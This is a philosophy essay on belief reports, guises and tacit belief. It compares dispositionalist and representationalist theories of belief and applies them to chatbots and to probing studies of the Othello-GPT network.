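No word in (1) refers to n, so Crimmins and Perry call n an *unarticulated constituent*. Someone who says "it's raining" while on the phone to Kansas City may mean that it's raining there, although the sentence mentions no place. Changing the words can also change the unmentioned item. Suppose a woman in Palo Alto, where it is morning, is on the phone to a friend in London, where it is evening. If she says "it's exactly 11 a.m.", she is talking about Palo Alto, but if she says "it's exactly 8 p.m.", she is talking about London. In the same way, replacing "Superman" with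 "Clark Kent" changes which notion the report is about.

Salmon's main objection to both context-dependent theories concerns inference. In a version about Lois, she believes everything Jimmy says, and Jimmy says that Superman is strong. It seems plainly to follow that Lois believes that Superman is strong. But if this conclusion also specifies how Lois takes the proposition, it doesn't follow, because the premises leave that open. Salmon anticipates the reply that any guise will do in such a conversation, but worries that a theory this flexible comes close to making "believes" ambiguous. Crimmins and Perry accept that even the inference from "A believes that S" to "A believes that S" can fail between conversations, since a belief sentence can be true in one and false in another.

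Both sides therefore have to reject something that seems obvious. Salmon has to count (2) as true, and his opponents have to reject some very simple logic. I don't think either problem is decisive.

### Does the verb have room for a guise?

Schiffer also raised what became the best-known objection to the hidden-indexical theory, the *logical-form problem*. He thought the theory was the best account of belief reports if natural language has a compositional theory of truth, but he doubted that it has one. Unlike "gives", the verb "believes" seems to have only two places, for a believer and a proposition. The phrase "under mode of presentation m" behaves like an *adjunct*, a grammatically optional extra such as "in the garden" in "Ann read the book in the garden". Yet the hidden-indexical theory makes the mode of presentation essential to whether the report is true.

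Mărășoiu also points out that if "believes" really takes three arguments, it is odd that competent speakers of English all have the impression that it takes two.

Peter Ludlow replied that the guise can be an adjunct, using a grammatical rule that builds a verb phrase from a verb, a sentence and an adjunct. Logic can quantify over what an adjunct contributes, as in "Ann read the book somewhere", so Schiffer's formula needs no third argument. Mărășoiu objects that the rule breaks a constraint in one influential theory of grammar, though he suggests that adding the adjunct in a separate step might fix this. Even with that fix, Ludlow's reply doesn't explain why a belief report should depend on an adjunct that speakers almost never utter.

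Richard Larson and Ludlow instead keep two arguments and change what the second one is. In their account it is an *interpreted logical form*, a tree diagram of the sentence that pairs each phrase with what it stands for. In simplified form, the trees for (1) and (2) are:

> [⟨"Superman", the man⟩ ⟨"is strong", strength⟩]
>
> [⟨"Clark Kent", the man⟩ ⟨"is strong", strength⟩]

The trees contain different words, so Lois can believe one and not the other. But this makes English words part of what she believes, so it is harder to explain how she and an Italian speaker could believe the same thing.

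Katarzyna Jaszczolt rejects the assumption behind the problem, that what a speaker communicates must have exactly as many places as the verb. On her view, the default reading of (1) is "Lois believes of Superman that he is strong", which involves no guise. A report involves a guise only when the context shows that Lois's way of thinking matters. Her view explains why the phrase is optional, and Mărășoiu prefers it as the more economical solution. But he complains that Jaszczolt speaks of degrees to which a report depends on ways of thinking without saying how to measure them.

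I think Jaszczolt's reply is the strongest of these, and the rain example supports it. "Rains" doesn't require an argument for location, yet rain always falls somewhere, so the number of arguments a verb takes is weak evidence about how many things the reported fact involves. Salmon doesn't face the problem, since on his account "believes" has two places.

### Guises that nobody can describe

Philosophers agree less about what guises are. Schiffer defines them by their role, as whatever fills the third place, and Salmon also leaves their nature open. For Crimmins and Perry they are particular items in the mind, and for Larson and Ludlow they are words. Schiffer's definition is hard to refute, but we learn little from it beyond the fact that something accounts for the difference between (1) and (2).

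If even philosophers can't say what Lois's guise is, Jimmy may seem unlikely to mean anything about it when he utters (1). Jennifer Saul doubts that speakers ordinarily communicate such information in any way. This doubt is especially serious for Frege, because on his view Jimmy would apparently have to grasp the sense Lois attaches to the name.

Crimmins and Perry reply that we can refer to someone's notion by its causes and effects. In an example they take from Mark Richard, a man sees a runaway steamroller heading for a woman in a phone booth and waves to warn her. He is also talking to her on the phone, but doesn't realise she is the woman he can see, so he doesn't mention the danger. We can talk about the notion that makes him wave, as opposed to the one that goes with the voice on the phone, without knowing what either is like from the inside. When there is a risk of confusion, we add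 a few words, such as "he thinks the woman *he can see* is in danger". When a speaker knows too little to single out one notion, the speaker can refer to a type of notion instead, such as the normal notion of Superman that readers of the *Daily Planet* have. This seems to me a good answer to the doubt, though it works only if the believer has notions to refer to.

Kripke's Paderewski case, from his 1979 essay *A Puzzle about Belief*, raises a further problem for the idea that guises are words. Peter hears about a pianist called Paderewski and accepts the sentence "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears about a Polish statesman called Paderewski. He assumes that this is a different man and that politicians are unmusical, so he rejects the same sentence. In fact Paderewski was both. The case involves only one name, so the puzzle can't come from substituting one name for another. Larson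 and Ludlow could say that Peter has two words that sound alike. But they are presumably two words for Peter because he thinks of the man in two ways, and then those ways of thinking, rather than the words, explain how he can both accept and reject the sentence.

Philosophers disagree about whether "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" is true. Salmon holds that it is, and that Peter also disbelieves that Paderewski had musical talent. On this view, if Peter came across the name a third time, took it to belong to yet another man and formed no opinion about his talent, he would believe, disbelieve and suspend judgment about one proposition at once. Crimmins and Perry discuss a similar case of Kripke's, about a Frenchman who doesn't realise that "Londres" and "London" name one city. Their account implies that the sentence about Peter is true in a conversation about concerts and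 false in one about politics. Kripke thought that such cases strain our ordinary practice of attributing beliefs, perhaps so much that it breaks down.

Crimmins and Perry also use cases like these to argue that beliefs are concrete particulars. They argue that however finely we classify beliefs by abstract objects such as propositions or senses, we can describe someone who has two beliefs in the same class. Kant similarly said that drops of water can be exactly alike and still be distinct.

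This is the best argument I know for inferring items inside the believer from belief reports. It does show that Peter has two of something but, as with Lois, they could be two groups of dispositions. Crimmins and Perry allow for something like this when they say that notions might be words in a language of thought, physical objects like file folders, or things "with more of a dispositional character".

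### Measuring minds

Robert Matthews questions whether we can learn anything about the structure of minds from the grammar of belief reports. He uses the term "reading off method" for the attempt to learn what attitudes are from the logical form of reports. In *The measure of mind*, Matthews (1994) instead compares belief reports with measurements, and presents this comparison as a threat to the usual assumption that attitudes are relations.

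When we weigh things, we assign them numbers in a way that preserves certain facts about them. If f(a) is the number we assign to a, then:

> a is heavier than b if and only if f(a) > f(b)
>
> f(a and b together) = f(a) + f(b)

A 20-kilo suitcase does not contain the number 20. Some features of the numbers correspond to facts about the luggage and some don't. A 20-kilo suitcase is twice as heavy as a 10-kilo one, and it still is if we weigh both in pounds. The number 20 is also even, but this doesn't correspond to any fact about the suitcase, whose weight in pounds is about 44.1. Matthews's 2007 book, also called *The measure of mind*, discusses such "representational artifacts", features of a measuring system that have no counterpart in what it measures.

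On the measurement view, propositions are the scale on which we locate people's states of mind. The proposition p has the man and strength as parts, but we can only find out whether Lois's state has matching parts by studying her. The proposition's parts might correspond to something in her, as the ratio of the numbers we assign to suitcases corresponds to something about the suitcases. Or they might be like the evenness of a number, which corresponds to nothing about the suitcase.

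Substitution failure then also looks less mysterious. A kitchen scale that shows only whole kilos can give the same reading for two bags of different weights, and a finer scale can show the difference without showing any new object inside them. The singular proposition p may be coarse in the same way, and speakers can make finer distinctions by choosing between "Superman" and "Clark Kent".

The measurement view doesn't exclude inner sentences either. Matthews's *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011) lists Dennett, Davidson and Field among the philosophers who began to develop it in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Field also analysed belief as a relation to an inner sentence.

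The analogy is incomplete, though. We can state exactly what the numbers preserve about weight, but someone still has to say which facts about a person the relations among propositions preserve. Logical consequence is an obvious candidate, but people fail to believe many consequences of what they believe. Unlike weights, beliefs can also be mistaken. Rattan cited normative and perspectival aspects of the attitudes as reasons to treat them as relations. In *The Elusive Case for Relationalism about the Attitudes*, Matthews (2017) replied by asking whether measurement accounts could explain these aspects equally well. But even if belief differs from weight in these ways, the differences don't justify inferring the structure of a mind from the structure of a sentence.

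The grammatical evidence is also less clear than it appears. If "that the earth moves" were a name for a proposition, we could replace it with "the proposition that the earth moves". But Bellarmine may fear that the earth moves without fearing any proposition, and "Pia hopes the proposition that the earth moves" is ungrammatical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this Prior's substitution puzzle, after the logician Arthur Prior. Some defenders of the relational analysis have replies, while other philosophers conclude that clauses beginning with "that" aren't names.

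### When is "the model believes that p" true?

The two-place grammar of "believes" doesn't refute the vehicle account. "Is a grandmother of" also has two places, yet a parent always links the grandmother to the grandchild. Fodor's schema likewise has a two-place attitude on one side of its "if and only if" and an inner representation on the other.

A three-place semantics doesn't prove the vehicle account either. Crimmins and Perry mention speed as another case with an unarticulated constituent. A car moves at sixty miles an hour only relative to something we treat as stationary, usually the road. So the fact has a third element that the sentence leaves out, but that element is outside the car. BEL, as Salmon sketches it, requires only a disposition to assent. The formula in Crimmins and Perry does require a concrete belief inside the believer, but their case for such beliefs also draws on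 arguments like Fodor's about what causes behaviour.

Suppose a chatbot agrees that New Orleans is in Louisiana but denies it when a user calls the city "the Big Easy". If its answers count as assent and denial, then on Salmon's analysis it both believes and disbelieves that New Orleans is in Louisiana. On the hidden-indexical theory, an engineer discussing questions that use "New Orleans" could truly say that the model believes this, and a colleague discussing questions that use "the Big Easy" could truly say that it doesn't. They wouldn't be disagreeing about the model. A researcher who tests a model with only one wording has evidence, at most, of what it believes under one guise.

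Whether the chatbot's answers count as assent is a separate question. In a relevant example from Crimmins and Perry, someone sees a man facing a distant building, doesn't realise that he is blind, and says "he believes that that building is far away". The speaker is trying to talk about a notion the man formed by seeing the building, but no such notion exists. On their account, the remark strictly speaking makes no claim, although the reply "he doesn't believe that" is true.

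On their account, if a language model has nothing that works like a notion of New Orleans, someone who says it believes New Orleans is in Louisiana makes the same kind of mistake. If believing is only a matter of having the right dispositions, the model could still believe this. The grammar of "believes" is compatible with both views.

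## Can someone believe what they have no stored representation of?

Since the grammar of "believes" fits both views, the two sides argue largely from cases. The best known is Daniel Dennett's story of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, thought it should get its queen out early, although nothing in the program meant anything like that. The description was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board.

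*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) relays Robert Cummins's suggestion for how such a habit could arise. Suppose the program prefers to move its less valuable pieces, but also prefers aggressive moves. Early in a game the less valuable pieces can rarely attack anything, so the preference for aggression often prevails and the program brings out its queen, even though neither preference refers to the queen or the opening.

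In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor quotes Dennett's story and admits that his own schema, as first stated, is too strong. He replies that a scientific theory only has to fit the cases it identifies as central. The water in the Charles River isn't pure H₂O, but chemists don't conclude that they were wrong about water. Chemists can say independently which samples are pure, though, and Fodor agrees that he needs to provide a similar test. His test is whether having the thought is an event in the system's thinking. By this test, a program must represent its data explicitly but need not represent its rules that way. The chess program has to represent the positions of the pieces because it computes its moves from them, but it need not represent the rule about the queen, which it never consults.

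Fodor has an independent reason to exempt rules. If a computer's rules were all written down inside it, with nothing built to carry them out, nothing would happen when someone turned it on. The machine that inferred "the street is wet" from two strings of symbols worked because the way it handled those strings was built in. Any vehicle account has to leave some rules unrepresented, so it doesn't imply that the chess program must contain a sentence about its queen.

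The schema also fails because a person can have a representation without a corresponding belief. When a woman ties her shoelaces, her brain may process representations of individual finger movements that nobody would count among her beliefs. Fodor sets such cases aside as well.

Suppose two programs play identical chess. One has the two preferences that Cummins describes. The other contains the instruction "get the queen out early" and consults it before every move. By Fodor's test, only the program with the instruction ever thinks that it should get its queen out early, though the designer's remark would help an opponent equally against either. Fodor's position holds up as an account of what thinking involves, since a rule that a system never consults is not part of its thinking. It is weaker as an account of when it is true to say that something thinks or believes, and on that question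 the example favours Dennett. The designer's remark is informative and apparently true, and Fodor treats it as derivative only because his theory counts other cases as central.

Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, complained that Fodor never justifies inferring the inner states he believes in from the usefulness of belief talk, which both of them accepted. Dennett still thought Fodor's boldness was a good research strategy. Geneticists had learned a great deal by treating genes as neat, separate items written in DNA, and could qualify that picture once they understood the molecular details. Psychologists might do the same with beliefs.

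One might also doubt that the chess program is an example of belief. Chandler thinks it is more natural to say that the program *wants* its queen out early. He also suggests how a system could believe something it doesn't represent. Roughly, a system tacitly believes that certain conditions hold if some part of it needs those conditions to do its job and nothing in it checks for them. A planet has no job to do, so it doesn't believe Kepler's laws, however closely it follows them. But Chandler's matching account of desire is broad. It implies that a fungus that catches a roundworm in a loop and strangles it wants to kill the worm, which few people would say except as a figure of speech.

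### Beliefs that follow from other beliefs

People also seem to believe many things that have never crossed their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has always believed that lions don't eat with knives and forks, though the thought has only now occurred to her. Philosophers call such beliefs *tacit*.

People may hold infinitely many beliefs that they have no stored representation of. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2025) describes a woman called Cynthia who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She would agree to any of these if asked, and be surprised to learn that it was false. Her brain doesn't have room to store a separate representation of each of these beliefs.

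Hartry Field, William Lycan and other defenders of inner representations therefore distinguished a stored core from everything else. Suppose Cynthia has stored a representation that means that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. Since she knows that Lucky Lager is a beer and that the door is part of the fridge, she can quickly work out that there is beer in the fridge, and also that there are fewer than five bottles of Lucky Lager in the door. In general:

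> Someone tacitly believes that P if and only if she has not stored a representation that means that P, but can swiftly derive P from what she has stored.

This definition counts too much as belief. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The digits of 112 add up to 4, so 112 is not divisible by 3. Anyone who knows the rule can work this out in a second or two, but it would be odd to say that she believed it all along. Before she did the sum, she was only disposed to *come to* believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia, by contrast, treats the belief that 13,652 divided by 4 is 3,413 like the one about lions, as something a person might always have believed without thinking of it. Most people would probably accept the lion example but hesitate over the division, and the definition doesn't explain why, unless "swiftly" means more than speed.

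Contradictions make the problem worse. Suppose someone has stored both P and not-P, as most people probably have for some P. From P she can derive "P or Q" for any Q, and from "P or Q" and not-P she can derive Q. By the definition, then, she tacitly believes everything. A vehicle theorist can reply that a derivation should count only if the person would actually reason that way, and nobody reasons this way from contradictions. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't help with the 112 example, because people do add up digits.

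In other cases the definition is too strict. The rule about the queen doesn't follow from anything the chess program has stored about the board, so by that definition the program couldn't believe it even tacitly. Similarly, one might say that English speakers know the rule for moving question words to the front of a sentence, as in "What did she buy?" If that rule is built into how their brains work, there may be no stored representation from which they could derive it.

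Fodor suggested that a person's dispositional beliefs are whatever follows from her occurrent beliefs by principles of inference that she explicitly accepts. He didn't mind if the boundary was vague, because he thought only occurrent beliefs cause anything. But suppose Cynthia gets up for a beer, and all she has stored is the representation about Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. On Fodor's view, unless she also derives "there is beer in the fridge" on the way, it is false that she got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge. The argument that beliefs must be separate inner causes began from ordinary explanations like this one, and a vehicle theorist who has to reject so many of them has less reason to trust the rest.

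### A billion beliefs about beer

Schwitzgebel thinks these difficulties are symptoms of a mistaken picture of the mind, which he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism and associates with Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum. Schwitzgebel attributes four commitments to it:

- *Presence.* In ordinary cases, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge has a representation with that content somewhere in her mind.
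- *Discreteness.* The representation is either there or not there. Apart from brief or rare exceptions, it is never half there or 23% there.
- *Kinematics.* Rational actions and inferences happen because beliefs and desires act on one another in virtue of their contents, or of structural features that go with those contents.
- *Specificity.* Each action or inference comes from a particular set of beliefs and desires, as opposed to others with similar contents.

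A vehicle account need not include all four. Fodor's schema by itself is mainly a version of Presence, and someone could accept it while allowing that representations fade in and out by degrees. But the argument that beliefs are separate causes seems to require Kinematics and Specificity too.

*Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) adds two more problems to the one about tacit belief. One, the Problem of Causal Specification, concerns which representations cause a given action. When Cynthia gets up from the couch, the cause might be a representation that means "there's beer in the fridge", "there's beer in the refrigerator door", "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge" or "there are at least three cheap bottled beers in the usual place", or it might be several of these together.

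To estimate how many candidates there are, imagine nine respects in which a belief about the beer can vary, including location, brand, price, number and type of container. Suppose that in each respect there are ten ways to fill in the details. These needn't exclude one another, since the same bottles can be in the kitchen, in the fridge and in the refrigerator door. The number of combinations is:

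> 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10⁹ = 1,000,000,000

Cynthia would plausibly agree to any of the billion statements without working anything out. If she had stored even 1% of them, she would have ten million representations of one unimportant fact about her kitchen. Specificity also implies that some exact number of the billion, such as one, two or 814,406, caused her to get up.

Schwitzgebel finds it absurd to suppose that someone who said Cynthia got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge would be wrong if a brain scanner showed that her active representation was about Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. He compares her action to the First World War, which had no single cause that one correct sentence could state.

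A vehicle theorist could answer that the scanner would refine the ordinary explanation without contradicting it, much as a doctor refines "he has an infection" by naming the bacterium. This removes some of the absurdity, but it doesn't explain why anyone should expect there to be an exact answer for the scanner to find. The woman who went into the café because it was cheap, and not because her brother worked there, acted on one of two quite different considerations. Her case gives some reason to think that beliefs about prices and beliefs about brothers can affect action separately, but no reason to think that "there's beer in the fridge" and "there's beer in the refrigerator door" can.

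### One big map

A natural response is to replace the billion sentences with one rich representation. Cynthia might have something like a map that shows the beer in her fridge and the fridge in her kitchen. The map could be blurred where she is unsure of the exact shelf or the number of bottles, and it could have labels for the brand. All the sentences about beer would then be rough descriptions of the same map. The idea is attractive because maps supply many related beliefs at once.

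Schwitzgebel answers that appealing to a map means giving up Presence. Cynthia no longer has a representation that means that there is beer in the fridge, only one that implies it, and that representation implies too much else. If her map contains a triangle, it implies that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, which she may never have learned. If the map contains a hidden contradiction, it implies every proposition.

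He also doubts that she could use such a map. In the traditional picture, a thinker brings a stored sentence into working memory, which holds only a few items at a time, so a representation with thousands of details wouldn't fit. If she attends to only part of it, someone can ask exactly which part influenced her, and the Problem of Causal Specification arises again.

It is also unclear where the map would stop. Cynthia believes that there is ketchup in the fridge, that the fridge is near the kitchen table, that the table came from Ikea, and that the nearest Ikea is thirty miles west. If she has a separate map for each of these subjects, she still has an enormous number of representations with closely related contents. If the maps overlap, it is even harder to say which one she used. If they are all parts of one map of the world, she uses that map in everything she does, and it no longer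 makes sense to speak of retrieving one belief and combining it with another.

The objection about working memory is less persuasive than the other two, because it assumes that using a representation requires bringing all of it to one place. A driver can use a road map without taking in every town on it. But this defense of the map departs a long way from Fodor's schema. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel describes the resulting dilemma. If any system with the right dispositions automatically counts as storing the representation, the vehicle account is only dispositionalism restated. If storing a representation requires a specific kind of architecture, the account makes a real claim, but the more specific the claim, the more likely it is to be false.

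### Half-believing

The Problem of Indiscrete Belief concerns people who neither clearly believe something nor clearly fail to. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore (2023) criticizes Schwitzgebel and identifies such cases as Schwitzgebel's main argument for dispositionalism. In one, a man slowly loses the ability to remember an old acquaintance's name over the course of his life. In another, a mother says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes and is apt to tell her therapist that she is worried. In a third, a person insists that white people are not superior to black people, yet behaves in ways that reveal a bias. If believing is having a sentence in the belief box, there should be a yes-or-no answer to whether each person has the belief, and there doesn't seem to be one.

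Schwitzgebel designed his own theory for these people. Each belief has a *dispositional stereotype*, a cluster of dispositions that we expect of someone who has it. These include dispositions to act, to feel and to draw conclusions, such as that there is beer in the house. They hold only other things being equal, so a believer can lie or act under threat without ceasing to believe. To believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough, and since matching comes in degrees, so does believing. The mother partly matches both the stereotype for believing that her son smokes and the one for believing that he doesn't. Once we have fully described her dispositions, there is nothing more to find out about what she believes.

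On this view, beliefs resemble character traits. Someone who believes he is a loser may say so on some days and not on others, expect to fail, aim low, and feel that he deserves insults. It would be strange to look for when the sentence "I'm a loser" entered his memory. Schwitzgebel contrasts this example with having a piece of information, such as "Sacramento is the capital of California", ready to retrieve. The contrast suggests that the storage picture fits some beliefs more naturally than others. What people usually test chatbots on is closer to the Sacramento example.

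### What dispositions may not explain

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who co-wrote *The best game in town*, replied to earlier versions of these arguments in 2018, before Cynthia's beer appeared in print. They argue that a vehicle account doesn't need a single store in which each sentence is either present or absent. The belief box was meant to explain how someone can believe, doubt and hope the same thing, and implied nothing about how memory works.

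Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think beliefs are stored in separate *fragments*, which may contradict one another. They use an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the railroad ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. He didn't notice the conflict because he never used all three beliefs together. The person with the racial bias may likewise have egalitarian beliefs in a fragment that controls what he says, and racist ones in a fragment that makes him cross the street to avoid someone. On this view, the mother believes both that her son smokes and that he doesn't. To explain the forgotten name, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish storing a representation from having access to it. A representation can be fully present even though fewer and fewer mental processes can reach it, or can reach it only with the right prompting.

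This is a good answer to the charge that vehicle accounts can't describe such people. But it is better than Schwitzgebel's description only if the fragments do more than match the behaviour, and psychologists would need evidence other than that behaviour to show that they do.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think questions about tacit belief have answers. Someone who knows that there are eight planets may or may not have stored the fact that there are fewer than 127. If she has to infer it, she should, other things being equal, take longer to judge it true, because inference takes time. They admit that raw speed can mislead. Recalling an old password may take longer than judging that there are more atoms in the universe than there have been presidents called Bush, though nobody has stored that comparison. Schwitzgebel doubts that experimenters could separate the time needed for inference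 from the time needed to understand the words, or from other sources of difficulty. His doubt seems fair for Cynthia's billion beliefs, many of which differ by only a word or two, but it is less convincing for the belief about the number of planets.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that psychologists have discovered things about belief that a list of dispositions leaves unexplained. People who have to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack of cards are faster and make fewer mistakes than people who have to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both groups have to pick out the same cards. On a vehicle account the difference makes sense, because the second group represents its task with negations and has to translate each spade into "not a diamond and not a heart". A dispositionalist can say that one group is disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly,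 but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask where those dispositions come from.

In another experiment on inference, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". They then responded faster to an 8 after a 3 appeared too briefly for them to notice, but an unnoticed 8 did not speed up their responses to a 3. Mere association between the two numbers should work in both directions, so the participants seem to have registered the form of the conditional. But they had just read the sentence, so, as with some of the evidence for a language of thought, the result may partly reflect how people process sentences.

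The largest body of evidence comes from *dissonance theory*, according to which people feel discomfort when they meet information that conflicts with their beliefs, and relieve that discomfort in whatever way is easiest. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend time turning knobs for no purpose, then paid them either one dollar or twenty to tell others who were waiting that it had been fun. Those paid one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid twenty. The explanation is that most people believe they are good. Twenty dollars was an adequate excuse for a small lie but one dollar was not, so people paid one dollar could keep thinking well of themselves only if the task had been fun after all.

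People also come to think better of an item after choosing it over a similar one, and worse of the item they rejected. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that this happens even to people with amnesia who can't form new explicit memories, which suggests that the adjustment is unconscious. But a choice may just reveal a slight existing preference, so experimenters have to rule that out before concluding that anyone's attitude has changed.

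Other findings concern how beliefs form and persist. In the *sleeper effect*, someone reads a claim in a source she distrusts and rejects it at once, but over the following weeks becomes more inclined to accept it. A vehicle theorist can say that she stored the claim, and that its link to the source faded faster than the claim did. It is harder to explain why a disposition she never exercised would grow stronger by itself. Mandelbaum argues that people automatically believe whatever they read or hear, and reject it only afterwards, if at all.

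Even if all these effects hold up, a dispositionalist can add them to the stereotype. Schwitzgebel allows scientists as well as ordinary people to say which dispositions go with a belief, and "tends to feel uncomfortable when the evidence goes against it" is a disposition. He can't explain from the stereotype alone why these dispositions occur together, but he doesn't try to, since he accepts that some underlying mechanism produces them and that it may be partly representational.

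Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that the dispositionalist must also explain what triggers the disposition. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and a disposition to go to the fridge likewise does nothing until some event sets it off. If that event is the activation of a representation, the representation is playing the role of the belief. If the dispositionalist says instead that the cause is some state of the brain, they reply that neuroscientists have found no kind of brain state that corresponds to a given belief, so the useful generalisations are all about representations. But this argument doesn't show that a representation of beer in the fridge must become active. Cynthia's sudden desire for a beer could be enough to set off her disposition, just as a blow is enough to break the glass. The cases of the cards and the lies are better evidence, because there the details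 of what people believed, or of how they represented it, affected what they did.

### Necessary, or only the best explanation?

Two claims have run together in this dispute, and the evidence bears on them differently:

*Necessity* is the claim that something believes that P only if it has an inner representation that means that P, or one from which P readily follows. *Explanation* is the claim that inner representations best explain why people act, think and feel as believers do.

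*Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* allows for accepting Explanation while rejecting Necessity, and someone can consistently do so. In it, Schwitzgebel imagines an alien, Alpha-1, with all the dispositions of someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge. He holds that this is enough for Alpha-1 to believe it, whatever is going on inside. One can agree with him about Alpha-1 and still think that people behave in these ways because they have stored representations. Schwitzgebel's examples about beer are a separate argument against a detailed version of Explanation, on which each belief has its own vehicle.

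The experiments support Explanation, though in a looser version than industrial-strength representationalism, because none of them shows that Cynthia has a separate representation for each of her beliefs about her fridge. To get from Explanation to Necessity, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add a principle about science, that a thing's nature is whatever figures in the best explanation of its behavior. On that principle, belief would be like water rather than like flight, and Alpha-1 might only appear to have beliefs.

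People may be using the word "belief" for two different things. The dissertation *How Beliefs Are Like Colors* distinguishes the attitudes that people attribute to one another, and to a cat who believes it is dinner time, from the cognitive states that some scientists posit. A stored representation could be necessary for those cognitive states without being necessary for the attitudes. Schwitzgebel prefers to keep the word for the attitudes people ordinarily care about, but his preference depends partly on the science. He wrote in 2016 that he would abandon dispositionalism if researchers ever identified the structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school.

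Unlike Explanation, Necessity could also commit us to denying that people have beliefs. Suppose neuroscientists found that human brains contain nothing like separate representations of what people believe, not even a map from which those beliefs follow. Explanation would then be false, and psychologists would look for a better theory. But if Necessity were true, Galileo would never have believed that the earth moves. Most people would sooner conclude that they had been wrong about what believing requires, which is a good reason to doubt that Necessity is part of the ordinary idea of belief.

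## What gives an AI system's internal states their content?

Even someone who doubts Necessity may want to know whether a language model has the kind of inner representations that would be enough for belief. Such a representation needs a vehicle, and something must make that vehicle represent, for example, that New Orleans is in Louisiana, rather than something else or nothing. Philosophers have several theories of content, which are easiest to compare using a network much simpler than a chatbot, one that represents only a board game, if it represents anything.

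### A network trained on Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "F5, D6, C3". They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board, and each square was just one of sixty tokens in its vocabulary. Training the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal from 93% to 0.01%. A version trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, which shows that the network hadn't simply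 memorised games.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, misclassified at least a fifth of the squares, not much better than they did on an untrained network. More complex, nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7%, against about 26% on an untrained network. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a complex probe might have computed the board itself rather than reading it from the network.

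Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed much of this suspicion by changing the labels. Their linear probes classified discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, and were correct for up to 99.6% of squares. Earlier linear probes that used "black" and "white" were correct for about 75%.

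A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be 1 if the disc on D3 belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then:

> c = m × t

No weighted sum of m and t separates black discs from white discs in all four cases, so a linear probe for colour can fail even when the activations plainly encode both m and t. A nonlinear probe can recover colour by, in effect, multiplying m and t. "Mine" and "yours" also suit the game, because the rules treat the two colours alike and the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move.

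A probe might still succeed by reading off which squares each player had used, even if the internal states carried no information about flipped discs. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by comparing the probe with a baseline that assumes no disc ever changes colour. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy.

The network also uses what the probes find. Li and colleagues altered its activations until their probe read one disc as flipped, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed, against 2.68 without the alteration. It did just as well with boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by steering along the "mine" or "yours" direction.

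Late in a game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it probably also uses shortcuts. A version trained on championship games is much less consistent. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a finding by Keyon Vafa and colleagues that this version may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board.

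The *D3 state* is the pattern of activations that the probe reads as "D3 is mine". The experiments establish that the main version of the network has this state and uses it. Whether the state *means* that the disc on D3 belongs to the player about to move depends on the theory of content.

### Information, and dogs at dusk

On informational theories, a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske gave a strict definition, on which a state s carries the information that p only if, given certain background conditions:

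> P(p | s) = 1

Others require only that s make p more probable. The D3 state easily meets this weaker condition, and a good probe is direct evidence that it does.

But information alone can't account for error. Suppose a woman's brain enters a certain state whenever she sees a dog, and also when she sees a dog-like cat at dusk. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that she is wrong about the cat. But the state correlates even better with "dog or dog-like cat at dusk". If a state means whatever it correlates with, she has correctly detected one or the other, and she can never be wrong. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

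The problem has a second part, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) also takes from Fodor. A pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina come between the dog and the brain state, and the state correlates with these too. In Othello-GPT, the list of moves comes between the board and the D3 state. Since the moves and the rules together determine the board, anything that correlates with the disc on D3 also correlates with a fact about the list.

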